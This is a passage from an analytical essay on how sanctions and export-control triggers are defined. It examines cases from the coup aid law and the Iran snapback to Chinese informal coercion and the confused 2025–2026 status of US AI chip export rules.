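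The law did not prevent the tests, but the wider threat of punishment may have delayed them. Morrow and Carriere cite a former Indian president, R. Venkataraman, who said that India prepared a test in 1983 but shelved it because of international pressure, and that the same thing happened in 1995. His account is stronger evidence for the effect of international pressure in general than for the effect of the Glenn amendment.

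### Findings avoided and findings delayed

Officials can more easily avoid making the finding that triggers the ban on aid after coups. The ban applies when the military deposes a "duly elected head of government", and it sets no deadline for deciding whether that has happened. In July 2013 the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had won an election the year before. Finding that this was a coup would have suspended $1.5 billion a year in aid, $1.3 billion of it military, according to Newsday. Reason's *Obama Administration Won't Call Morsi's Removal a 'Coup'* quotes the State Department's spokeswoman, Jen Psaki: "We have determined we are not going to make a determination."

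By October the US government was withholding most of the military aid anyway. Arab News' *US quietly observes coup law on Egypt aid, but shuns term* (2013) reported that officials had told congressional aides they had quietly decided to respect the coup law, though they still would not use the word "coup". Avoiding a formal finding gave them more control over when to resume aid. After a finding, aid to the government can generally resume only once an elected government takes office. Without a finding, officials can restart it when they like. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) describes officials avoiding a finding in the same way after coups in Honduras in 2009 and Niger in 2010. In Honduras the State Department accepted that there had been a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup". In Niger it suggested that the ousted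 president was no longer duly elected, because he had extended his own rule.

Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the facts trigger the coup law whether or not officials call the event a coup. That may be the better reading, but it does little to help a foreign government predict what Washington will do, because the officials who avoid calling it a coup also administer the aid.

Officials can also delay a finding to gain bargaining power. After soldiers deposed Niger's president in July 2023, the United States waited until October to call it a coup, hoping that the threat of losing aid would persuade the soldiers to reverse the takeover. *The United States Designates the Overthrow of Niger's Government a "Coup d'Etat"* (2024) recounts how this failed and how the new rulers ended military cooperation the following March. But the European Union had cut off its aid immediately and a regional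 bloc of West African states had quickly imposed sanctions. Neither measure restored the president, so the case gives little reason to think that a prompt finding would have worked better.

A statutory deadline limits this freedom but doesn't remove it. Under the chemical weapons sanctions law of 1991, a president who receives a formal request from the responsible committee chair has 60 days to report whether a government has used such weapons. Ed Royce, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made a request on March 15, 2018, eleven days after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. The committee's *Royce Formally Requests Administration Comply with Chemical and Biological Weapons and Warfare* (2018) shows that he was still waiting in late July. The finding against Russia came on August 6, about twelve weeks after the deadline. The State Department's *Determinations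 Regarding Use of Chemical Weapons by Russia* (2018) included both the finding and a certification under the law's waiver clause.

The law then required a second round of penalties within three months unless Russia met set conditions, including on-site inspections and reliable assurances about its future conduct. On November 6 the State Department told Congress that it could not certify that Russia had met them. It announced the second round only in August 2019, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. State Department Details New Skripal-Related Sanctions On Russia* (2019). The penalty came about nine months late even though the trigger was precise, the finding was on record and the consequence was mandatory. Reluctance to confront Russia can't fully explain the delay, because the administration had expelled 60 Russian officials soon after the attack.

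### A loose trigger with an automatic consequence

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let any participant decide that the trigger for restoring sanctions had been met. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations Security Council ended its sanctions. The other parties wanted a way to bring the sanctions back that Russia and China could not veto. They chose a loose trigger, under which any participant could notify the Council of an issue that it deemed "significant non-performance" without a court or inspector having to agree.

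A document circulated at the United Nations (2025) sets out the exact steps that followed the notification. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If it did not adopt one, the old sanctions applied again as before. A permanent member, which can normally veto new sanctions, could therefore restore the old ones by vetoing the resolution, and deadlock also restored them.

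Britain, France and Germany (the E3) used the procedure on August 28, 2025. The E3 (2025) told the Council that they relied on "clear factual evidence". They had little time left, since the arrangement was due to expire on October 18 and the procedure took 30 days. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), China and Russia proposed extending the arrangement by six months. The Council adopted no resolution to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned on September 27.

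Iran and Russia called the notification unlawful. They could hardly dispute that the E3 deemed Iran to be in breach, so much of their argument was about procedure. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) said that the E3 had bypassed the deal's process for resolving disputes, and the Russian government said that the E3's letter did not count as a notification. According to a United Nations (2025) chronology, the E3 had already written in an earlier letter, dated August 12, that they had started the dispute process in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this at the time. At a later Council meeting, Britain cited over 60 reports by international nuclear inspectors, while Russia and China still objected to the proceedings.

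The Europeans also had a lot of discretion over timing. More than five and a half years passed between the start of the dispute process and the notification, and the text did not specify which breach would lead to it. The automatic part made the threat hard to block, but Iran still could not easily predict when it would be carried out. It also did not ensure enforcement, because each government applies UN sanctions through its own laws, and one that considers them void has an excuse to trade. The design also gives Iran little assurance that compliance would end the sanctions, because lifting them again would require a new Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

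### Whether to allow waivers

Morrow and Carriere argue against waivers, drawing on Thomas Schelling. He argued that someone making a threat should state what they will do, not what they may do, and that the threat works best when the final decision is partly out of their hands. If the president can waive a penalty, the target will ask whether it is useful enough to earn a waiver. Morrow and Carriere would therefore keep the Glenn sanctions automatic and allow exceptions, if at all, only by a new act of Congress.

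In May 1998, the law roughly required an act of Congress to waive the penalty, and Congress passed its first exception within two months. Such a requirement makes a threat more credible only if legislators are less willing than presidents to make exceptions, and they were not when wheat sales were at stake. Hathaway suggests that Congress likes waivers because they let members take a tough position while leaving the president responsible for the penalty and any harm it does.

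The simplest argument for giving officials discretion is that sanctions can harm the country that imposes them. Besides the lost wheat sales, officials feared that economic collapse in Pakistan would strengthen Islamic radicals or tempt the country to sell nuclear technology, which would have defeated the purpose of the sanctions. Legislators who write an exact trigger can't foresee every such case.

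Banning waivers may push discretion back into the finding. As an invented example, suppose that officials make the finding in 90% of cases and then waive the penalty in 40% of those, so that the penalty applies in 54% of cases. If Congress abolishes the waiver and officials respond by making the finding only half the time, the penalty applies in only 50% of cases, and the law is applied less honestly. The coup law's history fits this pattern. The Council on Foreign Relations published an argument that the Obama administration should have applied the law to Egypt and asked Congress for a waiver, as the government had for Pakistan in 2001. Congress added a general waiver in the budget for 2023 to make the law's application more consistent and transparent. The State Department first used it in 2024, for maritime security aid to Gabon. The change did not end the delays, as the case of Niger shows.

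Waivers should also help in bargaining, because a government that can't lift a penalty has nothing to offer for compliance. In 1999 the State Department preferred the power to lift sanctions on India and Pakistan to an earlier draft that would have suspended them for five years, because it could then trade relief for concessions. But bargaining achieved little. In June 1998 the US had asked both countries to sign the nuclear test ban treaty, stop producing bomb material and refrain from deploying nuclear weapons. By November it was easing sanctions in return for a pause in testing and steps towards tighter export controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*. Both governments had watched Congress vote for relief without asking for anything, so they had little reason to concede more.

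A waiver probably does least damage to deterrence when the target must meet stated conditions to get it. In July 1987, Adelman proposed invoking the Solarz amendment and then waiving it only if Pakistan stopped its illegal purchases and accepted a verifiable halt to enrichment above 5%. A waiver used that way is close to an exit condition. When Reagan issued a waiver six months later, he cited American strategic interests and a Pakistani promise to tighten its purchasing procedures, but the waiver left the enrichment unchecked.

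## The case for leaving triggers undefined

Congress defined four triggers that applied to Pakistan's nuclear programme, and the programme kept advancing between them. Advocates of undefined triggers say this is what normally happens when a government states a line. They argue that a target will go right up to a line if it knows where the line is, whereas a cautious target that doesn't know will stay well back. They also argue that no drafter can list every harm in advance. An opinion piece in The Hill, an American political newspaper, praises President Eisenhower for never specifying which provocation would bring which response, and advises leaders to avoid declaring red lines where possible.

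The argument comes from military strategy, and so does most of the evidence for and against it.

### Conduct just below the line

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling compared the problem to telling a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades, and no single step is different enough from the last one to punish. Strategists call this salami tactics because the challenger takes what it wants one slice at a time.

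*Salami Tactics* (2021) models the choice in two stages. A state decides whether to seize a small gain, and its rival then decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate, by means such as force or economic sanctions. The rival accepts the loss when the harm it would suffer from retaliating outweighs the present and future influence it expects to save. Seizing small gains is most attractive when retaliation would do the rival a lot of harm, the gain is easy to take and hard to reverse, the rival has little fear of further losses, and the state expects more gains to follow. In an invented example, imposing a sanction does 10 units of harm to the government that imposes it, and each small loss does it 3 units. No single loss justifies the sanction, but five losses add up to 15 units.

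This is a weakness of thresholds, but leaving the trigger undefined may not fix it. The rival in the model tolerates each slice because punishing it is not worth it, and that would still be true if the rival had never announced a line. A defined trigger might even help if it counts the running total and commits the government to act once the total is large enough.

The best data on the question count against vague lines. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) collects the cases since 1918 in which a state seized territory and left its adversary to react. Two-thirds of these land grabs targeted a gray area, either an island between two countries' main territories or an ambiguous stretch of border. Challengers looked for places where the line was unclear and took what they could without starting a war. The figure does not show how many gray areas nobody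 tried to seize, and governments may care less about remote islands. Still, if uncertainty deterred states, gray areas should have been among the safer places.

Clear lines also have limits. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman warns that a clear declared policy is "no panacea" and recommends tripwires, meaning troops stationed where an advance would run into them. The nearest equivalent in trade law is a penalty that applies automatically. Lebovic (2016) warns in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that officials can fixate on what they can measure. He argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on where to set a red line.

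Chang-Liao and Fang (2022) defend ambiguity in the American commitment to Taiwan, where the stakes are much higher. Beijing keeps the option of invasion but mostly uses pressure short of war, and they expect it to adjust that pressure to stay short of any line Washington draws. They argue that ambiguity lets the United States and its allies respond more flexibly. But Beijing developed this strategy while American policy was already ambiguous, so ambiguity evidently did not prevent it. At most, the case suggests that a clear line might have made the pressure worse by showing Beijing which forms of it were safe.

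### Harms that nobody listed

A stronger argument is that legislators cannot foresee every threat. When Congress wrote "unusual and extraordinary threat" into IEEPA in 1977, nobody would have thought to list attacks on computer networks. Because the phrase was left undefined, President Obama could use the act in 2015 to authorise sanctions on foreign hackers. Under a closed list of triggers, he would have had to wait for a new law.

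But a power to punish unforeseen conduct can deter it only if the target suspects that the conduct might be punished. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 after Washington had failed to give a clear warning, and the United Nations Security Council imposed a near-total trade embargo four days later. The embargo was severe, but its trigger had not been announced, and it came too late to influence Iraq's decision to invade.

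A government can also use open wording as a stopgap. Obama's 2015 order described the kinds of attack that could bring sanctions, including damage to critical infrastructure and the theft of trade secrets, so foreign hackers had more warning than under the 1977 statute alone. But the open-ended power behind those triggers still raises questions.

### A line that the target has to guess

Whether a target keeps well clear of an undefined trigger depends mainly on the size of the penalty. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, Calfee and Craswell (1985) derived this result for people and firms subject to vague laws. Uncertainty gives them some chance of escaping punishment, which encourages them to go further. But it also means they can make punishment less likely by holding back more, which encourages caution. Either effect can be larger, even when officials are as likely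 to be too lenient as too strict.

Suppose a target gains one unit of benefit from each unit of some activity, up to a maximum of 15, and loses C if it crosses a line. It is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the average result. If it knows the line is at 10, it can stop there and keep 10, or continue to 15 and keep 15 − C. Continuing leaves it with 3 when C is 12 and 7 when C is 8, so it stops at 10 in both cases.

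Now suppose that the target knows only that the line is equally likely to lie anywhere from 5 to 15. The first 5 units are safe. Beyond that, each unit of activity adds 1 to the gain and ten percentage points to the chance of the penalty, so at any level x from 5 to 15 the target can expect

x − C(x − 5)/10

When C is 12, an extra unit adds 1.2 to the expected penalty but brings in only 1, so the target stops at 5. When C is 8, the expected penalty rises by only 0.8 per unit, so the target goes to 15. It then incurs the penalty with certainty but still nets 7, more than the 5 it would get by staying safe. The table adds a case in which the line is only slightly vague.

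| What the target knows about the line | Activity when C = 12 | Activity when C = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| It is at 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It is somewhere from 8 to 12 | 8 | 8 |
| It is somewhere from 5 to 15 | 5 | 15 |

More generally, if the line can lie anywhere within w units of 10, for w up to 5, the target stays at the safe end of that range as long as C is larger than 5 + w. Each extra unit of vagueness therefore adds a unit of restraint if the penalty is large enough, but it also raises the penalty needed by one unit. Vagueness reduces restraint when penalties are modest, and a lot of vagueness is much riskier than a little.

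The penalty here is the same for a slight breach as for a gross one, which affects how people respond to a vague trigger. Calfee and Craswell found that if violators pay only for the harm they do beyond the line, the penalty for a slight breach is close to zero, and uncertainty then leads people to do too much of the restricted activity but never too little. A government that plans to start with a small sanction and add to it should therefore expect a vague trigger to produce less extra caution than it would for a government that threatens a heavy penalty at once.

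Risk aversion usually strengthens the case for vagueness. Calfee and Craswell show that it increases the incentive to be cautious when violators pay for the full harm they cause. It makes no difference in the example above, because stopping at 5 and going to 15 both have certain results. Risk aversion matters when the line might be further than the target can go. If the line is anywhere from 5 to 25 and C is 18, going to 15 gives the target an equal chance of gaining 15 or losing 3, for an average gain of 6. A risk-neutral target would choose that gamble over a certain gain of 5, but a risk-averse one may well not. Leaders who expect to lose power or territory by waiting may instead seek risk, and take gambles that look bad on average.

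Suspicion of a bluff weakens a vague threat more than a clear one. In the same example, suppose that C is 12 but the target thinks there is only a 75% chance that the government will impose the penalty after a breach, so the expected penalty is 9. If the target knows the line is at 10, it will still stop there, because crossing would leave it with 6 on average. If the line could be anywhere from 5 to 15, the target can safely have only 5, so it goes to 15 and gets 6 on average. A government that won't say where its line is probably also makes the target more likely to suspect a bluff, because the government can later claim that the target never crossed the line.

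Even when vagueness works, some of the restraint it produces may be unwanted. The target that stops at 5 gives up 5 units of activity that the government did not object to. The government will be pleased if that activity is harassing a neighbour, but if it is ordinary trade or research, the government's own companies lose business too. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that more uncertainty may change a firm's conduct only slightly while the higher chance of punishment reduces its profits substantially. *Probabilistic Compliance* goes further against vagueness, concluding that people tend to comply more when the law is less uncertain.

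### Leaving something to chance

Schelling generally preferred threats that a government will act to threats that it may act. He warned that if a government says only that it may act and then does nothing, its opponent learns that the government prefers to do nothing whenever it has a free choice (Schelling, 1980). Advocates of ambiguity often cite his phrase about a threat that leaves something to chance, but his argument supports them less than the phrase suggests.

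The exception is a threat whose outcome the threatener does not fully control. During the Cold War, few people could believe that Washington would deliberately start a nuclear war over a small Soviet advance, but it was believable that a small war might get out of hand through panic, a false alarm or misread orders. Washington could therefore threaten to risk a nuclear war without threatening to start one. In Schelling's illustration, a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war may be frightening enough to stop an opponent, and if the opponent is not deterred, there is still a nineteen-in-twenty chance that both sides survive.

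An undefined trigger for a trade restriction leaves little to chance. When BIS sends an is-informed letter or a committee adds a firm to the Entity List, officials have chosen to act, so a target has to guess what they will decide. Governments also have less need to threaten a penalty that is only possible. A sanction does not destroy the country that imposes it, so a government that finds the full penalty too costly can threaten a smaller one with certainty. Allied governments, members of Congress, and others whom the president cannot control do introduce some chance. In 1998, though, Congress used its independence to lighten the penalties on India and Pakistan.

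McDermott attributes the element of chance to leaders, who differ in their tolerance for risk and their emotional self-control. This applies to trade as much as to nuclear crises. A rival may hold back because it cannot predict what an impulsive president will do, but such a president may also punish a rival that has held back. Schelling saw this problem in his own examples, such as a watchdog that bites some people who are not trespassing. The more often the dog does this, the less people gain by staying off the property.

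He made a better case for unpredictability where exact lines cannot be drawn. Every commitment has some threshold below which nobody will enforce it, and challengers probe to find it. A government can make probing less attractive by sometimes reacting when it doesn't need to. This works only if it has actually reacted in the past, including to some conduct that hardly deserved it.

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais, in *Drawing Red Lines Right* (2014), distinguished vagueness about the line from vagueness about the consequence and advised governments to avoid combining them. Many sanctions threats make a clear demand but leave the penalty open. In an early version of the TIES data, 74% of threats were specific about what the target had to do, and 47% were specific about what would happen if it refused.

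### Russia in 2021 and 2022

The threats against Russia were vague at first. By December 2021 Russia had massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine. On December 7 President Biden warned Vladimir Putin that a military escalation would bring "strong economic and other measures", and a few days later the G7 group of rich democracies promised a "severe" cost. Officials hinted at penalties on banks, technology exports and the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline but published no list. The vagueness was useful because European Union sanctions need the agreement of every member state, and a public list would have exposed disagreements over energy and banking.

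The trigger became less clear on January 19, 2022, when Biden said at a press conference that the allies might end up arguing over how to respond to a "minor incursion". The White House issued a correction that evening, and the next day Biden said that any movement of assembled Russian units across the border would be an invasion. The original remark probably described allied opinion accurately, so the correction could change the official position but do little to change what Moscow expected.

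On February 2, Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, warned that an adversary can ignore a red line, though they did not think the United States should abandon red lines altogether. Putin tested Biden's red line on February 21, when he recognised two separatist regions of eastern Ukraine as independent and ordered troops into them. The White House banned most American trade and investment in the regions that day. Its officials hesitated to say whether this was the invasion that would bring the main sanctions, partly because Russian forces had been operating there since 2014. Biden's definition of an invasion, given a month earlier, had not dealt with troops already across the border. On February 22 he called the move the beginning of an invasion and announced the first penalties, on two state-owned banks and Russian government debt. Germany halted Nord Stream 2 the same day.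 The full-scale invasion began on February 24.

Ambiguity about the trigger explains little of this failure. Russia launched a full-scale attack, which every version of the threat had covered. If it had been relying on doubt about the trigger, it would have done best to stop at the separatist regions, where the allies might have split over their response.

Ambiguity about the consequence is a more plausible cause. Days after the invasion, the allies imposed their heaviest financial penalty, a freeze on roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which they had not announced beforehand. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said in March that nobody predicting the sanctions could have imagined it. If he was telling the truth, Moscow had underestimated C, and a specific warning might have corrected the estimate. But Russia could also have used the warning to move its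 money out of reach. Governments often face this trade-off with financial sanctions, because the target can prepare for a penalty described in detail.

Overall, the better explanation seems to be that the threatened penalty was too small. Putin appears to have expected a quick victory and to have valued control of Ukraine enormously, so B was very high. Russia kept fighting for years after it knew what the sanctions were, but that is weaker evidence than it looks, because leaders find it harder to abandon a war than to refrain from starting one. Putin also said a few days before the invasion that the West would impose sanctions whatever Russia did. That may have been propaganda, but if he believed it, q was high as well. On the day of the invasion Biden told reporters, "No one expected the sanctions to prevent anything from happening", although his own officials had been saying the sanctions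 were meant to deter. This case resembles a penalty below 5 in the example with the line at 10, where the target will accept the penalty whether or not it knows where the line is.

### China's unannounced penalties

China's informal trade pressure is better evidence for leaving triggers undefined. According to a brief from Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, Beijing reacts selectively, denies punishing anyone and leaves other governments to guess what will provoke it. Criticism of Chinese human rights policy or a ban on a Chinese technology firm may or may not bring a response. In the brief's account, this uncertainty leads foreign officials to censor themselves and avoid bold policies.

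In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American system for shooting down North Korean missiles. Beijing objected that the system's radar could cover Chinese territory. It never announced trade sanctions, but Chinese inspectors closed dozens of supermarkets belonging to Lotte, a South Korean conglomerate that had provided land for the system, citing fire safety. Travel agencies stopped selling group tours to South Korea, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by nearly half in 2017. Because China published no measure, Seoul had little to challenge under international trade rules, and Beijing could ease the pressure without admitting that it had applied any.

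South Korea kept the missile-defence system. In October 2017, China and South Korea agreed to repair relations after South Korea said it had no plans to add more batteries, join an American regional missile-defence network or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan. South Korea presented these as its existing positions, but China may still have discouraged it from taking those steps. That would fit the wider finding that threats prevent new conduct more easily than they reverse existing conduct.

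Andreas Fuchs and Nils-Hendrik Klann measured the economic effect of such pressure in *Paying a Visit* (2013), using exports to China from 159 countries between 1991 and 2008. Countries whose top leaders received the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan religious leader, exported less to China afterwards. The effect appeared only under Hu Jintao, who led China from 2002, and disappeared by the second year after a meeting. This penalty is modest. Because the study measured trade, it cannot show how many leaders decided against a meeting.

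Norway's experience suggests how that can happen. After the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded the 2010 Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, a jailed Chinese dissident, Beijing froze political contacts and Norwegian salmon exporters met new obstacles at Chinese ports. Norwegian ministers declined to meet the Dalai Lama when he visited in 2014, and in 2016 the government promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests. Australia, by contrast, did not withdraw its April 2020 call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 when China restricted its barley, wine, coal and other exports. Australian coal and barley producers found other buyers, and China began lifting the restrictions in 2023.

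The difference roughly matches the numerical example. Declining a meeting with the Dalai Lama is a small sacrifice for a government, so even a modest and uncertain trade penalty can be large by comparison. Giving up a missile-defence system or accepting public humiliation is a much larger one. Self-censorship is therefore likely to be most common on matters that the target cares little about.

These cases also involve less uncertainty about the trigger than Pacific Forum suggests. Every foreign ministry knows that Beijing objects to official meetings with the Dalai Lama, but not whether Beijing will impose a penalty, on which industry, or for how long. China's record is thus better evidence for leaving the penalty unstated than for leaving the trigger undefined. Deniability also has a drawback for Beijing, because a government that cannot tell what will provoke the next penalty has reason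 to reduce its dependence on Chinese trade. In 2023 the European Union adopted a law that allows it to retaliate against economic coercion, including coercion that the other government never formally announced.

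## The argument from predictability

Most of the companies and governments that a trade restriction affects have done nothing to provoke it. An American server maker, a Malaysian data centre and the Dutch trade ministry all have to plan around controls aimed at China. The argument for predictability is that such companies and governments will invest more, comply more readily and cooperate more if they can foresee when a restriction will apply. Companies that can't foresee this may put off investment, give up trade that is still lawful, or redesign their products to avoid the restricting country's parts. Economists have measured delayed investment well, abandoned trade less well, and the loss of customers through redesign hardly at all.

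### Investment put off

A company that builds a factory or sets up foreign distributors can't recover most of the money if a government later closes the market, so it has a reason to wait. In an invented example, a project costs 100 and brings in 160 if the market stays open but only 40 if it closes, and the chance of closure is 25%. Investing now earns 30 on average. Suppose the government will decide within a year, and a year's delay would reduce revenue by 10. If the company waits and invests only when the market stays open, it has a 75% chance of earning 50, which is 37.5 on average. It therefore waits, even though investing now would be profitable on average. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever the chance of closure is above about 14%.

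The best test of this reasoning comes from American tariffs on Chinese goods. From 1980 the United States charged Chinese goods the same low rates as goods from most of its trading partners, but the president had to renew those rates every year and Congress could object. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989, the House of Representatives voted each year on whether to end them. It voted to end them three times, but the Senate never did. In October 2000 Congress made the low rates permanent, to take effect once China joined the World Trade Organization, which it did at the end of 2001. The tariffs that importers paid hardly changed, but they no longer faced the yearly threat of higher ones.

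Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, compared thousands of products before and after the change. The average tariff on Chinese goods in 2000 was 4%, and it would have risen to 31% if Congress had ended the low rates. The possible increase varied between products, and Chinese exports to the United States grew faster from 2000 to 2005 in industries that had faced a larger one. This was true only where companies must spend heavily to start exporting, which is consistent with the argument about waiting. The result held after they allowed for other shifts in American demand and Chinese supply. They estimate that removing the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by 32 log points (about 38%), around a third of the growth in those years. The threat had harmed American consumers as much as a permanent tariff increase of 13 percentage points.

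Predictability also hurt some American workers. Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, found that American industries lost more jobs after 2000 if the threatened tariff had been further above the actual one. An industry at the 75th percentile of this gap lost about 8% more of its employment than one at the 25th. They found no such pattern in the European Union, which had given China permanent low tariffs in 1980. The American losses occurred partly because companies had been holding back from moving production to China while higher tariffs remained possible. A representative of the toymaker Mattel told Congress in 2000 that the risk of losing the low rates might be small but that the consequences "would be catastrophic", because toys would face a 70% duty. More than eighty corporations announced plans to shift production to China in the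 seven months from October 2000.

These studies are strong evidence that an unpredictable threat holds back investment, but weaker evidence for defining triggers. Ending the threat also lowered the average tariff companies could expect, which accounts for some of the extra trade. Handley and Limão attribute a large part of the effect to narrowing the range of possible tariffs around the same average, and the rest to fixing tariffs below that average. More importantly, Congress removed the threat completely, whereas a government that defines a trigger keeps it. The estimates are therefore closer to an upper limit on what defining triggers could achieve.

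A company also gains little from a defined trigger if it can't predict whether events will meet the definition. In the 1990s, some in Washington wanted to tie low tariffs on Chinese goods to conditions such as China's human rights record. Even with such a condition written down, an American toy importer could hardly have predicted whether China would meet it. The head of Tyco Toys told a Senate committee in 1996, "Conditionality means uncertainty." The most useful triggers for exporters depend on facts they can check themselves, such as a product's properties or a customer's ownership.

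### Lawful trade abandoned

Companies often avoid more trade than the law forbids, which is known as over-compliance. Banks and shippers are especially prone to it, because they earn little from each transaction and risk a large penalty. For example, a bank might earn $10,000 for financing a shipment but have to pay $5 million if the shipment breaches sanctions. The bank does better to refuse if it thinks the chance of a breach is above 0.2%, and unclear wording in the rules can easily push its estimate that high.

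Western countries restricted trade and finance with Russia in 2014 after the annexation of Crimea, and Russia retaliated by banning many food imports from them. *Friendly fire* (Crozet and Hinz, 2020) used a trade model to estimate that, by the end of 2015, the conflict had reduced Russia's exports by $53 billion and those of 37 sanctioning countries by $42 billion. Most of the Western loss was in goods that Russia had not banned. An earlier version, *Friendly fire* (Crozet and Hinz, 2017), put the banned foods' share of the Western loss at only 9%. That version also excluded arms, energy equipment and other goods whose export Western governments had restricted, so most of the loss it measured was in goods that companies could still lawfully sell.

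French customs records helped to explain the loss. Exports fell further in products that depend heavily on trade finance, and there was little sign that Russian consumers had turned against French goods. French exporters mostly failed to replace the lost sales in other markets.

Only some of this is over-compliance. The conflict would have made Russia a riskier place to do business even if Western governments had written clearer rules, and the financial sanctions named particular banks, so their targets were fairly clear. The study shows that a restriction can cost far more than the trade it bans, but not how much of that loss clearer wording would have prevented.

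### Customers who design out the supplier

Satellites are the usual example of customers avoiding a country's parts. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites on its list of controlled weapons, so a single controlled American component could bring a whole foreign satellite under American licensing. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded by offering a satellite advertised as free of such parts, so that customers could launch it on Chinese rockets without American permission. The United States returned most commercial satellites to civilian controls in 2014.

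The customers were avoiding both a strict rule and unpredictable licensing, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. But once customers have paid for a redesign, they may not come back even if the government later clarifies its rules. For AI chips, the argument applies mainly to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil. China has reason to replace American chips whether or not the rules are clear, because the controls are meant to deny it the best ones.

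Allied governments face a similar choice. If they copy an American control, their companies lose sales, and they lose them for nothing if the United States later trades the control away. Allied governments therefore need to know a control's purpose as well as its scope. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) asks "what is the desired end state of U.S. export controls" and treats the question as unresolved.

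### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, days before it left office. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with detailed exemptions. Mondaq's *Reversal Of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules* describes its three tiers of countries, with few restrictions on close allies, moderate ones on a middle group, and severe ones on a group that included China. A buyer in the middle group could import the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without these counting towards its country's quota, which was roughly 50,000 over three years. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply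 with most of the rule.

Two days before that deadline, BIS said that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the department had "announced a rescission", but a second version of the press release said "initiated". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noticed the difference. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, because a repeal required formal rulemaking and a year later Commerce had not taken the necessary steps. It also found that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion.

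A replacement for the Diffusion Rule might have settled the matter, but the administration withdrew a draft in March 2026 without explanation, according to Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. A company that shipped chips in 2025 could therefore face a penalty in 2030 under a different president, although it could argue that it relied on the press release.

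The sharpest disagreement was over the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another section of the regulations and made it part of the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it did not say whether the older one still applied.

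On Sunday, May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement applied. It reasoned that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the policy of non-enforcement had never covered it. An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" had by then been circulating in Washington for two days. Hawkins's *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* and The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) reported the following accounts of the year before the guidance.

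| Who | Was a licence required? | What happened? |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Yes, throughout | Any unlicensed sale broke the law |
| Some other Trump officials and export-control practitioners | Not until May 31, 2026 | Officials are looking into whether companies made such sales |
| Nvidia | Yes for its direct sales, under a letter addressed to it | Its partners behaved as though no loophole existed |
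| Chris McGuire, a former State Department official | No | Chinese companies bought the chips, "very likely at scale" |
| The anonymous memo | No | BIS confirmed this in writing to one company in spring 2026, which BIS denies |

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right about the sales. In The Star's report, one industry source estimated that companies had exported hundreds of thousands of chips, while Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales had occurred. Some companies applied for licences to ship Nvidia chips to the Chinese firm Alibaba in Malaysia, so these companies at least assumed the licence requirement applied.

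The requirement's wording was clear, because the need for a licence depended on where a customer's parent had its headquarters, which an exporter could look up. But the exporter couldn't look up whether the requirement was in force. A cautious server maker might have applied for a licence while a competitor shipped at once. The competitor broke the law if the requirement was in force, as BIS maintains; otherwise, the cautious company lost business unnecessarily. The confusion also weakens enforcement, because a seller accused of a violation can point to a year in which BIS said nothing.

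Nvidia and AMD were better informed than the server makers because BIS had sent both companies is-informed letters about sales to Chinese customers. Such letters are hard to foresee, but these gave their recipients more certainty than the published rule gave everyone else.

BIS was clearer about its suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gave an end date of November 9, 2026, so exporters could tell on any given day whether the rule applied, even if they couldn't be sure what would happen afterward.

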